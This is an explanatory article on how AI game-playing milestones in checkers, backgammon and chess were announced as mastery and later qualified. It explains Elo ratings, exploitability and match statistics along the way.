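# Game-playing milestones in AI: how they were announced as mastery and later qualified

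## What it means to say that a program has mastered a game

Since the 1960s, researchers, companies and journalists have repeatedly announced that a computer program has mastered a game, solved it or overtaken its human players, and later evidence has narrowed many of those claims. In 1962, a checkers program by AI pioneer Arthur Samuel won a single game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master, and news reports left the impression that computers had solved checkers. Nealy won a rematch a year later without losing a game (Schaeffer and Lake, *Solving the Game of Checkers*, 1996), and checkers was not solved until 2007.

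A milestone claim is a public statement that a program has reached a named level at a game. A qualification is later evidence, or a later argument, that narrows what people can conclude from the claim. Qualifications can also go out of date when developers fix a weakness or a stronger program comes out a few months later.

### Beaten, human-level, superhuman, mastered, solved

The narrowest milestone claim is that a program beat a named champion. It covers only the games played, and luck can strongly affect the result of a short match. In a game without draws, a program exactly as strong as its opponent wins a single game half the time and wins at least four games in about 19% of five-game matches. The one win by Samuel's program would have been weak evidence even if its opponent had been a real master playing at full strength.

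"Human-level" is vague because it could refer to a typical adult, a strong club player or the world champion. When a test consists of many games, it also depends on how the scores are averaged. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues re-examined results on Atari video games, a standard test suite for learning programs. They replaced the plain average with a weighted one that does not change when copies of a game or program are added. Under this weighting, a human player tied with the best programs, which they took to suggest that no program had yet performed better than humans on the suite.

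A superhuman program is stronger than the best human players in ordinary play, but it is not necessarily unbeatable. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker as superhuman. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives its own list of superhuman programs but adds that "they are not perfect".

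"Mastered" has no agreed definition. Writing about checkers, Schaeffer and Lake call a game publicly solved when the media believe computers have solved it, practically solved when a program is better than every human but still imperfect, and provably solved when someone has worked out the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it. An announcement of mastery usually means that the game is practically solved at most, but a reader can easily take it to mean provably solved.

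Schaeffer and Lake distinguish three grades of provable solving, which they take from the computer scientist Victor Allis. A game is ultra-weakly solved if mathematicians know who wins under perfect play but have no strategy for doing it. Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides, is ultra-weakly solved on large boards, where the first player wins under perfect play but nobody knows how. A game is weakly solved if a known strategy secures the perfect-play result from the starting position, and strongly solved if such a strategy is known for every possible position. Both kinds of strategy must run on reasonable computing resources. Otherwise chess would already count as solved, since exhaustive search would find perfect play given unlimited time.

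Checkers is weakly solved. Perfect play leads to a draw, and the program of Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues never loses from the opening position. But the proof does not necessarily contain the winning continuation after an opponent's blunder, because proving a draw did not require it. A program that used only the proof might draw with a beginner whom any decent club player would beat. Solving a game is therefore neither necessary for superhuman play nor enough to make a program the best at beating people.

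### What an Elo rating measures

Claims of superhuman strength often rest on an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The system carries the name of Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who designed it for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, prints a table in its rating regulations that gives 0.64 and 0.92 for the same gaps, because the table comes from a slightly different curve.

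After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400 and at 40 for newcomers. A player with a K of 10 gains 5 points for beating an equal and less than 1 for beating an opponent rated 400 points lower.

The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore compares a player with others in the same pool, but doesn't show how far that player is from perfect play. Some small games are exceptions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets perfect play at zero in its experiments on Hex, which is possible because a perfect program already exists for boards up to 9×9. Chess and Go on full-size boards have no perfect program to use as a reference.

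The formula also assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption. If three players each always play a different move, they end up with equal ratings, so the formula predicts an even contest for every pair, although paper beats rock every time. Balduzzi and colleagues show a similar cycle among real Go programs. They compared an older program, Zen, with two versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, one relying on a network that evaluates positions and the other on a network that proposes moves. The evaluating version beat the proposing version in 70% of games, the proposing version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the evaluating version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

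Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent that a program beats will inflate the program's rating. If a second scissors player joins the trio above, rock scores two points out of three against the other players and paper scores one, so rock gets the highest rating and paper the lowest, even though paper still beats rock every time.

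Elo is still useful, even though a rating is an average over a particular group of opponents. In most games, the higher-rated player usually wins, and people also use the method well beyond chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) mentions its use for rating language models in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the models' answers.

### Self-play and search

Most of the famous game programs combine two techniques. The first is self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. In the form that Brown and Sandholm describe, the program starts by playing at random and gradually shifts towards the actions that did better against its earlier versions. This requires no human games. Variants of self-play have produced strong programs for backgammon, Go, poker, and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

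Search means looking ahead from the current position during play. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, cuts it off at some depth because the full tree is too large, and estimates how good each position at the cutoff is. It then works backwards to choose a move, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. The estimates may come from hand-written rules or from a neural network trained by self-play.

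A program's strength can vary dramatically with how much it searches, so it has no single level of play. KataGo is an open-source Go program whose search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that one KataGo network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search. With 4,096 visits, the same network is much stronger than the best humans.

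### The worst case: best responses, equilibria and exploitability

An Elo rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has played. Game theory offers a second measure, the program's result against the most damaging opponent it could face. Martin Schmid's thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) introduces the idea with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent replies, while the other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen to one. The second move is better against an opponent who replies at random, but a competent opponent will find the reply that wins the queen.

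The best response to a fixed opponent is the strategy that does best against that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. A strategy's exploitability is how much less it earns per game, on average, against its best response than a player earns when both sides play equilibrium strategies. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

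Rock-paper-scissors makes the numbers easy. Count a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. In equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time at random, and v* is 0. Now take a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a uniformly random opponent this player breaks even, as every strategy does. Against somebody who always plays paper, half the games are losses, a quarter are ties and a quarter are wins:

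½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (+1) = −0.25

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and that a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. The best response is to always play paper, which wins an average of 0.25 points per game, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. The same player averages 0.25 points per game against anyone who always plays scissors. In a club with three scissors players for every paper player, this player would average 0.125 points per game and look fairly good.

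In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player chooses each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against any opponent. In more complicated games, opponents make mistakes and, as Brown and Sandholm note, equilibrium play profits from them. A player could try to profit more by targeting those mistakes, for instance by always playing paper against an opponent who favors rock. But this makes the player exploitable, since the opponent can switch to scissors.

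Brown and Sandholm also use rock-paper-scissors to show why ordinary search fails when players hide information. Suppose the first player picks a move in secret and the second player then replies. A program playing first looks one move ahead and assumes that the reply is equally likely to be rock, paper or scissors. Every move then has an expected value of zero, so the program may as well play rock every time. But the second player can then switch to paper and win every game. Unlike the value of a chess position, the value of a situation in poker depends on the strategy that led to it, because that strategy determines what the opponent can infer about the hidden cards.

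### Why a high average does not bound the worst case

A program could play 100 opponents equally often, beat 99 of them every time and always lose to the other. It would score 99%, which FIDE's table converts into a rating 677 points above the opposition. But if other players could copy the method that reliably beats it, the program would score 99% only until they learned it.

Self-play can correct a weakness when a copy of the program finds and exploits it, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, but real training runs in large games have no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, running at superhuman settings, in over 97% of games. In poker, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found that leading programs separated by tiny fractions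 of a bet per hand in competition lost several big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand to a simple method that targeted them.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a standard learning program for 100,000 games each of Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses. In Leduc poker, the best responses to the trained program won a total of 4.78 chips across both seats. Against a player who picks legal moves at random, they won 4.74. The trained program was also slightly more exploitable than random play in Liar's Dice. Its head-to-head losses to a near-equilibrium player, 0.72 per game in Leduc poker, gave little indication of how exploitable it was.

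Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability can fail to distinguish a strong program from a weak one. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest asking how hard the exploit is to find, for example how much training an attacker needs.

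Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for large games, because the calculation must cover the whole game. This is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes (about 10^14 decision points) and infeasible for the no-limit form (about 10^160) or Go (about 10^170). Researchers instead train or program an attacker and see how much it wins. The attacker's winnings set a lower bound on the program's exploitability, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit, since a better attacker may exist.

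### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the two alternate seats. Whatever one player wins, the other loses. At equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching strategy, so no switch can reduce the first player's average winnings.

With a third player, the second step of the argument fails. A player who gains nothing by switching strategies can still move money from one opponent to the other. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) give an example in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, using a four-card deck and a one-chip ante. In the equilibria they found, the second player always loses 1/48 of a chip per hand. By changing how often they bluff with weak cards, the second player can set the first player's loss anywhere between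 1/48 and 1/32 of a chip, and the third player gains whatever extra the first player loses. All three players remain in equilibrium throughout, and the first player cannot prevent the extra loss.

Opponents may also act together, and a Nash equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For the three-player version of Guts, another simple poker game, *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) proves that no strategy guarantees that the first player will at least break even against the other two.

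Choosing an equilibrium is also a problem. In the Lemonade Stand Game, players simultaneously pick spots on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player separately computes one and takes a place in it, the resulting spacing will almost certainly be uneven. Brown and Sandholm found no theoretical target convincing for six-player poker, so they aimed to beat elite professionals consistently. That goal is reasonable, but it means a claim of mastery in a many-player game rests on the match record, without the theoretical guarantee available for two players.

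### Four questions for a milestone claim

1. Against whom did the program play, and over how many games? A champion's one bad day can settle a short match, and a long series against weak opponents may reveal little about strong ones.

2. Under what conditions? Time limits, computing power and changes to the rules all matter. So does what the program can see of the game, and whether its opponents had a chance to study it beforehand.

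3. Does the evidence concern the average or the worst case? Match results and Elo ratings bear on the average. A bound on the worst case takes a proof or an exact best response.

4. Which skill does the win demonstrate? Deep calculation, fast reactions and an opponent's unfamiliarity with machines can all win games, and the announcement may credit the program with something broader, such as strategy or understanding.

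## Checkers and backgammon: early victories and what they showed, 1962 to 2007

### How Samuel's program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote his checkers program to study machine learning. He preferred checkers to chess because the simpler rules of checkers let him concentrate on the learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two learning methods.

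The first was rote learning, in which the program stored positions from its games, each with the score its look-ahead had produced. If a three-move search reached a stored position whose score also came from a three-move search, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings early, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

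In the second method, the program learned to score positions. Samuel supplied 38 features of a position, such as how freely the pieces could move, and the program used 16 of them at a time, each multiplied by a weight. He also fixed one rule in advance, that having more pieces is good. Two versions, Alpha and Beta, then played each other. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted its weights to shrink the difference. Beta kept its weights for the whole game but copied Alpha's if Alpha won. Samuel reports that after 28 games of this early form of self-play, people called the program "a better-than-average player".

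Weak opponents could distort what Samuel's checkers program learned. When an opponent blundered, the program's score for its own position rose unexpectedly, and it adjusted its weights as if the earlier score had been wrong. Samuel fixed this by making the adjustments smaller when the score rose unexpectedly.

In 1959, Samuel claimed that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. That was a low standard, since he described the programmer as "not a very good checker player" in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967).

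### The game against Nealey

In 1961 the editors of an anthology on artificial intelligence asked Samuel for his program's best game. To get one, he challenged a strong player, Robert Nealey, a blind checkers player from Connecticut. An IBM publication called Nealey "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players". The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer looked into this description for his 1997 book *One Jump Ahead*, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints his findings. Nealey had not been state champion when he played the program in 1962. He won the title four years later, and no recognised master had ever won it. He also didn't play in the major national events.

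Schaeffer also checked the game with his own program, Chinook. The game was heading for a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave Samuel's program a king for nothing. Nine moves later Samuel's program made a blunder that should have let Nealey draw, though Samuel praised the move in his notes as a masterstroke. Nealey also missed the draw, lost, and wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending.

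Nealey won one game and drew five in the rematch, which was played by mail over more than five months. They were level over all seven games, so the program may well have been about as good as Nealey. The publicity was mainly wrong about how good Nealey was.

The program soon did worse against real champions. Schaeffer reports that in 1966 it played four games each against the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel instead reports a 1965 match in which Hellman won four games by mail and drew a hurried one in person. These may be different events, but neither account includes a win for the program. In an unpublished draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel adds that even players below master strength learned to steer the program into positions that it played very badly. IBM's *The games that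 helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record "mixed", which overstates a record of draws and losses.

### "Didn't Samuel solve that game?"

Other people claimed that Samuel had solved checkers, though he never claimed it himself. Schaeffer collected examples from the 1970s, including a 1979 article in *Omni* magazine which stated that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. Even experts repeated the inflated description of Nealey. The 1990 obituary *Arthur Samuel*, by John McCarthy and Ed Feigenbaum, two founders of the field, called Nealey the state champion and number four in the nation. Feigenbaum had been one of the editors who asked for the game.

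Schaeffer argues that the myth pushed researchers towards chess and left checkers largely neglected for over 25 years. When he asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency in 1992 why it had rejected his checkers proposal, the official's reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" This is one remark, retold by a disappointed applicant, and researchers had other reasons to choose chess. A group at Duke University also built a strong checkers program in the 1970s, so the neglect wasn't total. Still, the remark shows that a false milestone claim could cost a researcher funding three decades later.

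### BKG 9.8 against Luigi Villa

On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, a backgammon program called BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had won the world title a day earlier, by 7 points to 1. Its author, Hans Berliner, was a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world champion of correspondence chess. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980), he calls the win the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in a recognised intellectual activity. The program scored each legal move with a formula whose weights changed smoothly as the game went on. It did almost no searching, because the dice create about 400 possibilities per turn.

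Berliner claimed a milestone in his paper's title, but the text contains most of the qualifications a critic would raise. The match was an exhibition played for $5,000, not for the championship. It lasted only five games because players can double the stakes during a game and so win several points at once. Berliner's analysis "confirms that Villa, as expected, is certainly the better player".

Berliner (1980) describes the games in *Computer Backgammon*, an article for *Scientific American*. The program failed to find the best play in eight of its 73 unforced turns, while Villa made the technically correct play almost every time. In the third game the program accepted a doubled stake when it should have conceded. Villa was on his way to winning, but unlucky rolls forced him to leave pieces exposed, and the program hit one and won. In the fifth game the program fell behind in the race to bring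 its pieces home. Over the next 12 turns each, it rolled 31 more pips (the points on the dice) than Villa, but it still had only about a 20% chance of winning. Then it rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces.

Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 pips. The difference between two players' totals after 12 rolls each therefore has a standard deviation of about 21 pips, so a given player should lead by 31 or more about 7% of the time. The program won four of its seven points in the two lucky games.

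Even without a record of the dice, the score would have been weak evidence that the program was as good as Villa. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player had about a one-third chance of beating a world-class player in a match to 7 points. A program exactly as good as Villa would have had a one-half chance, so a win was only about one and a half times as likely for such a program as for a good intermediate player.

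A longer match measures strength better, but the improvement comes more slowly than one might expect. Robertie's *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship* records that Villa won his title in a final that ended 25–22. If every point were a separate contest with the same odds, a player with a one-third chance of winning a match to 7 would still have about a one-fifth chance of winning a match to 25. Doubling makes real backgammon more complicated, but a single match of either length is a poor measure of strength.

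Villa may also have underestimated his opponent. The organisers used a comic robot to play the program's moves, and it had become tangled in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony. Backgammon players knew the weak commercial machines of the time and had no reason to expect anything better.

The program was still a competent player. In the week before the match, it had won about 80% of its games against journalists, and experts applauded several of its moves against Villa. Berliner rated it "advanced intermediate" and thought he was still slightly better. *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* (Bishop, 1979) added "Well, not exactly" after introducing the program as the new champion.

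Stronger evidence came in 1992 from TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained on about 300,000 games against itself. According to IBM, it won 19 of 38 games at a World Cup of Backgammon event. That is a much larger sample than five games, but the result is consistent with a true winning rate anywhere from about one third to two thirds.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Schaeffer started the Chinook project at the University of Alberta in 1989 to beat the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley. The Chinook team's accounts of how many games Tinsley had lost in four decades range from three to five. Schaeffer recounts in *Man Versus Machine* that Chinook earned a title match by finishing second to Tinsley at the 1990 US Open. The checkers federations did not want a computer playing for a human title, but Tinsley wanted to play Chinook, so he resigned his title and signed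 up for the match anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

Tinsley and Chinook played in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and 33 ended in draws. One of Tinsley's wins was a forfeit in a drawn position.

The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of his health and gave up the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died the following April. Under the rules, Chinook became champion without winning a game in the rematch, and its developers were unhappy about that.

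The draws could not show who was better. Tinsley and Chinook had drawn four more games at the US championship that summer, making ten draws in a row, but 33 of their 39 games in 1992 had also been draws. At that rate, ten straight draws would happen about 19% of the time even if nothing had changed since Tinsley's victory.

The match conditions would have made a Chinook win harder to interpret too. Before the match, its developers changed its style of play and hid a much larger library of openings, so Tinsley had prepared for a different version of the program. Human players also commonly save surprises for championship matches, but this means a short match partly tests preparation.

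Chinook's later results support the claim that it was superhuman. In 1994 and 1995 it lost one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and commercial programs. *Checkers Is Solved* dates Chinook's clear superiority over all human players to 1996, but Tinsley had died by then, so nobody could test the program against him.

### The proof that checkers is a draw

Schaeffer and his colleagues then asked what happens if both sides play perfectly, a question that doesn't depend on any opponent. To answer it, they combined two searches that met in the middle, and they published the result in July 2007.

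One search worked backwards from the end of the game. A player who has the only piece on the board has won. Every line of play from a two-piece position either leads to a one-piece position or repeats forever, which is a draw, so the team could work out the result of every two-piece position. They continued up to ten pieces, and in 2005 they finished a database with the correct result for 39 trillion positions.

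The other search worked forwards from the opening. A managing program kept a tree of the moves examined so far and picked the most important positions to evaluate next. Other programs then searched from those positions, often until few enough pieces remained to look up the result in the database. Checkers suits this method because players must capture when they can, which empties the board quickly.

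The manager at first counted a position as a win if Chinook estimated a large advantage, and built a provisional proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold repeatedly until the proof no longer relied on estimates.

Checkers could be solved without working out the result of most positions. To prove that Black, who moves first, can at least draw, a program only has to find one good opening move and check it against every White reply. It can then prove that Black can't force a win by finding one good White reply to each opening move. The same shortcut applies to later moves. The final proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, and the forward search took about 10^14 computations. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, five million times that number.

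Some news coverage overstated the result. *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007) describes the team as "sifting through" all 500 billion billion positions. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) credits them with a file of full information on every legal position. That would make checkers strongly solved, but the team had only weakly solved it. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* quotes Schaeffer's more careful statement: "The starting position, assuming no side makes a mistake, is a draw."

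The difference matters to serious players because tournament organisers draw the first three moves at random to make games less predictable. Some of these openings are much worse for one side, and one of the 19 in the proof is a loss for Black. Players who know that the normal starting position is a draw therefore still don't know the result of perfect play from the opening they are given.

The database records who wins from a position, but not how many moves the win takes. In one ten-piece position, it takes 279 moves, counting both sides. A person cannot check the whole proof by hand. The team verified its calculations, had some parts checked independently, and compared the main lines with human analysis. The comparison found only unimportant errors, all in the human analysis.

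Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues wrote that solving checkers would establish computers as better than all fallible humans. From the normal starting position, their program can never lose, even to a player as good as Tinsley, and no number of match games could have proved that. But the version of Chinook that Tinsley faced in 1994 could still lose. After he withdrew, the organisers flew in Don Lafferty, another grandmaster, for a replacement match, and Chinook lost a game to him because of a bug.

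## Chess: Deep Blue in 1997 and AlphaZero in 2017

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. No reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions before. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, without losing any of their 100 games. Critics objected that Deep Blue had played too few games to prove it was stronger than Kasparov, and that DeepMind had chosen match conditions that handicapped Stockfish.

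### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue grew out of a project that Feng-hsiung Hsu began as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell joined IBM after Hsu finished his doctorate in 1989.

Deep Blue chose its moves by search, and its main advantage was speed. Jonathan Schaeffer, the leader of the Chinook project, attended the match and wrote the report *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* with the computer scientist Aske Plaat. The report describes a supercomputer with 512 chips designed only for chess. It examined about 200 million positions per second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes it normally spent on a move.

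People wrote the rules Deep Blue used to score positions. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time on its chess knowledge from August 1996, and several other grandmasters played test games against it. Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon, helped tune the scoring with his neural-network methods. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell says the team doubled the machine's speed between its two matches with Kasparov and built much more knowledge of good and bad positions into the chips.

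### The two matches

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied its play, found weaknesses, and won three of the other five games and drew two, for a 4–2 victory. Most experts expected him to score at least four points again in 1997. His rating had just reached 2820, his highest to that point.

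Kasparov won the first game of the rematch and Deep Blue won the second. They drew the next three. In the sixth, Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

The press treated the 1997 match as a contest between humanity and machines. *Newsweek* put it on the cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and some articles compared the damage a Deep Blue victory would do to human self-esteem with the effect of Galileo's and Darwin's work. IBM estimated that it got $500 million of free publicity, twice as much as in 1996. The company's match website described checkers, which nobody had yet solved, as a trivial game like tic-tac-toe.

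Researchers were more cautious. Schaeffer and Plaat called the victory a milestone in computing history, but answered "No, at least not yet" to the question of whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human players. The proceedings of a workshop that summer, AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), include papers titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Deep Blue is Still an Infant".

### The disputed games

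The best-known story about game 1 concerns a bug. On its 44th move, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook for no apparent reason, and it resigned a move later. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Campbell later told him the program had failed to settle on a move and picked one at random. Kasparov and his team didn't know this and took the move as a sign that the machine had looked extraordinarily far ahead.

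How much the bug's random move contributed to Kasparov's defeat is guesswork. Some people conclude that it rattled him and decided the match, but it didn't cost him the first game, and Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant afterwards. Kasparov himself blamed game 2, which he said "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating properly for the rest of the match.

In game 2, Kasparov chose the kind of slow, closed position that computers were supposed to play badly. Deep Blue outplayed him, and he resigned. Chess players on the internet soon discovered that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side cannot escape. His assistants told him the next day.

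If Kasparov had found the draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Schaeffer and Plaat think the missed draw distracts from how well Deep Blue played, and they point out that most classic games between humans also contain mistakes. That is a fair judgment of the game, but the deciding point in the match still came from Kasparov's resignation in a drawn position.

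Kasparov also suggested, based on Game 2, that people had made some of Deep Blue's moves. He argued that only the world's top players could have found one quiet bishop move, and that a machine capable of finding it would not have missed an "easy" draw a few moves later. Schaeffer and Plaat had a simpler explanation. Deep Blue had at first rated a queen move that won material highest. When a deeper search showed that this move gave Kasparov good play in return, it spent about 15 minutes searching for a better one. Its search was deep enough to find the bishop move's advantages but slightly too shallow to find the draw, which Kasparov also missed.

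Kasparov asked for printouts of the program's calculations, and complained in an article two weeks after the match that he still hadn't received them all. IBM later published the logs on its website. IBM's own logs can't rule out cheating, but nobody has produced evidence of human help, and Kasparov wrote in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017) that he no longer believed IBM had cheated. His complaint about the arrangements was stronger. IBM was both his opponent and the match's sponsor, so it paid even the officials who were supposed to be impartial. Schaeffer and Plaat accept this point without doubting the officials' honesty, but add that the same arrangement hadn't bothered Kasparov when he won in 1996.

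Kasparov lost game 6 in the opening. He chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played against people, and on his seventh move he made a well-known blunder. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two standard moves in the wrong order. The game lasted less than an hour and is weak evidence about who would have won from a normal position.

Kasparov also had chances in the drawn games. He missed at least one win in game 4, and many experts expected him to win game 5 until Deep Blue found a series of moves that secured a draw. Schaeffer and Plaat conclude that he played the better chess but failed to take his opportunities. But saving bad positions was part of Deep Blue's strength, and Kasparov wasn't clearly the better player if he couldn't win good positions against it.

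After the match, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games that autumn, with an independent organiser. He also asked to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance. He had had to prepare for the 1997 match without knowing how the new machine played, while his own games were public. IBM refused the rematch and retired Deep Blue within months, so its team never had to show that the machine could beat other grandmasters, or Kasparov once he had studied its play. Schaeffer and Plaat complained that IBM had "bought the right to play Kasparov". Chinook had qualified for its title match by playing in a tournament.

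### What six games can show

Even without any disputed games, the match would have been weak evidence that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. Three of the six games were draws, so the result depended on the other three, of which Deep Blue won two. Suppose the players were equally strong, so that each had a one-half chance of winning any game that wasn't drawn. The chance that Deep Blue would win at least two out of three is

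3 × (1/2)³ + (1/2)³ = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

Three games can't split evenly, so one player must win at least two, and two equal players are equally likely to do so.

A machine that won three quarters of its decisive games against Kasparov would score two wins and a loss 42% of the time, and a machine equal to him would do so 37.5% of the time. The result therefore barely distinguishes between them. A machine that won only a quarter of the decisive games would get that score 14% of the time, so the match was better evidence that Kasparov no longer had a large advantage than that Deep Blue had overtaken him. Over both matches he was still ahead by 6.5 to 5.5, although the 1997 machine was much stronger than the one he had beaten in 1996.

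The ten-game rematch might not have settled the question either. If half of its games had been draws, as in New York, five would have been decisive, and even a 4–1 score in those could have been luck. Only winning all five, which an equally strong player would do about 3% of the time, would have made luck an unlikely explanation.

### How later programs settled the question

For several years after 1997, matches between champions and computers were close. Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with a version of Fritz. These draws did not support the idea that computers had surpassed human players. They also don't show that Deep Blue was weaker than Kasparov, because the later programs ran on much more ordinary hardware.

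The balance then shifted quickly toward computers. In 2005 Hydra, a machine with special-purpose hardware, won five games and drew one against Michael Adams, one of the world's ten best players. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2 without losing a game. Critics could have found fault with that match too, because Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move, but by then it was one of several results favoring computers.

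Programs have since beaten grandmasters despite starting with a handicap. In 2007 Rybka started each game of a match against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn down and won 5.5–2.5. In 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2.5–1.5 with a different handicap in each game. More recently, a version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero has won many fast games against grandmasters starting without a knight, a piece worth about three pawns.

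Nobody now disputes that chess programs are superhuman. In Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, a collection of reactions from 2017, the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave said that he "wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish". Top players have long used the programs for analysis and training. The Slovak grandmaster Ján Markoš writes about this dependence in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* (2026), an essay for the Czech magazine *Respekt*. He says in effect that machines have ruled chess for a long time. According to the essay's introduction, players now hardly look for answers in their own heads.

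The gap is harder to measure. Wesley So, another grandmaster whom Doggers quotes, guessed that AlphaZero's rating might be 3700 or more. If that rating and Kasparov's 2820 came from the same pool of players, Kasparov would be expected to score about 0.6 points in 100 games under the Elo formula. But programs' ratings now come almost entirely from games against one another, so handicap games are a more direct test.

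The 1997 announcements that a computer had overtaken the best human at chess were at worst premature. The six-game match didn't prove the claim, and some of the credit Deep Blue received belonged to later chess programs.

Kasparov no longer contests the result. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), he jokes that he was "the first knowledge worker to lose their job to a machine". He argues that AI has serious risks but enormous benefits, for example in medicine and road safety, and that forecasts of imminent human extinction contain few specifics. Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026) summarises his view that AI is an excellent tool but not a superintelligence that will replace people. He was more impressed by AlphaZero, at least within its own field. In a 2018 editorial that ChessBase quotes, he wrote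 that it showed "machines can be the experts, not merely expert tools".

### How AlphaZero learned chess

Twenty years after Deep Blue, the best chess programs still worked in much the same way. They scored positions using features and weights chosen by people, and they used alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative. AlphaZero replaced both the scoring and the search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its method, a version of the one DeepMind had already used for Go.

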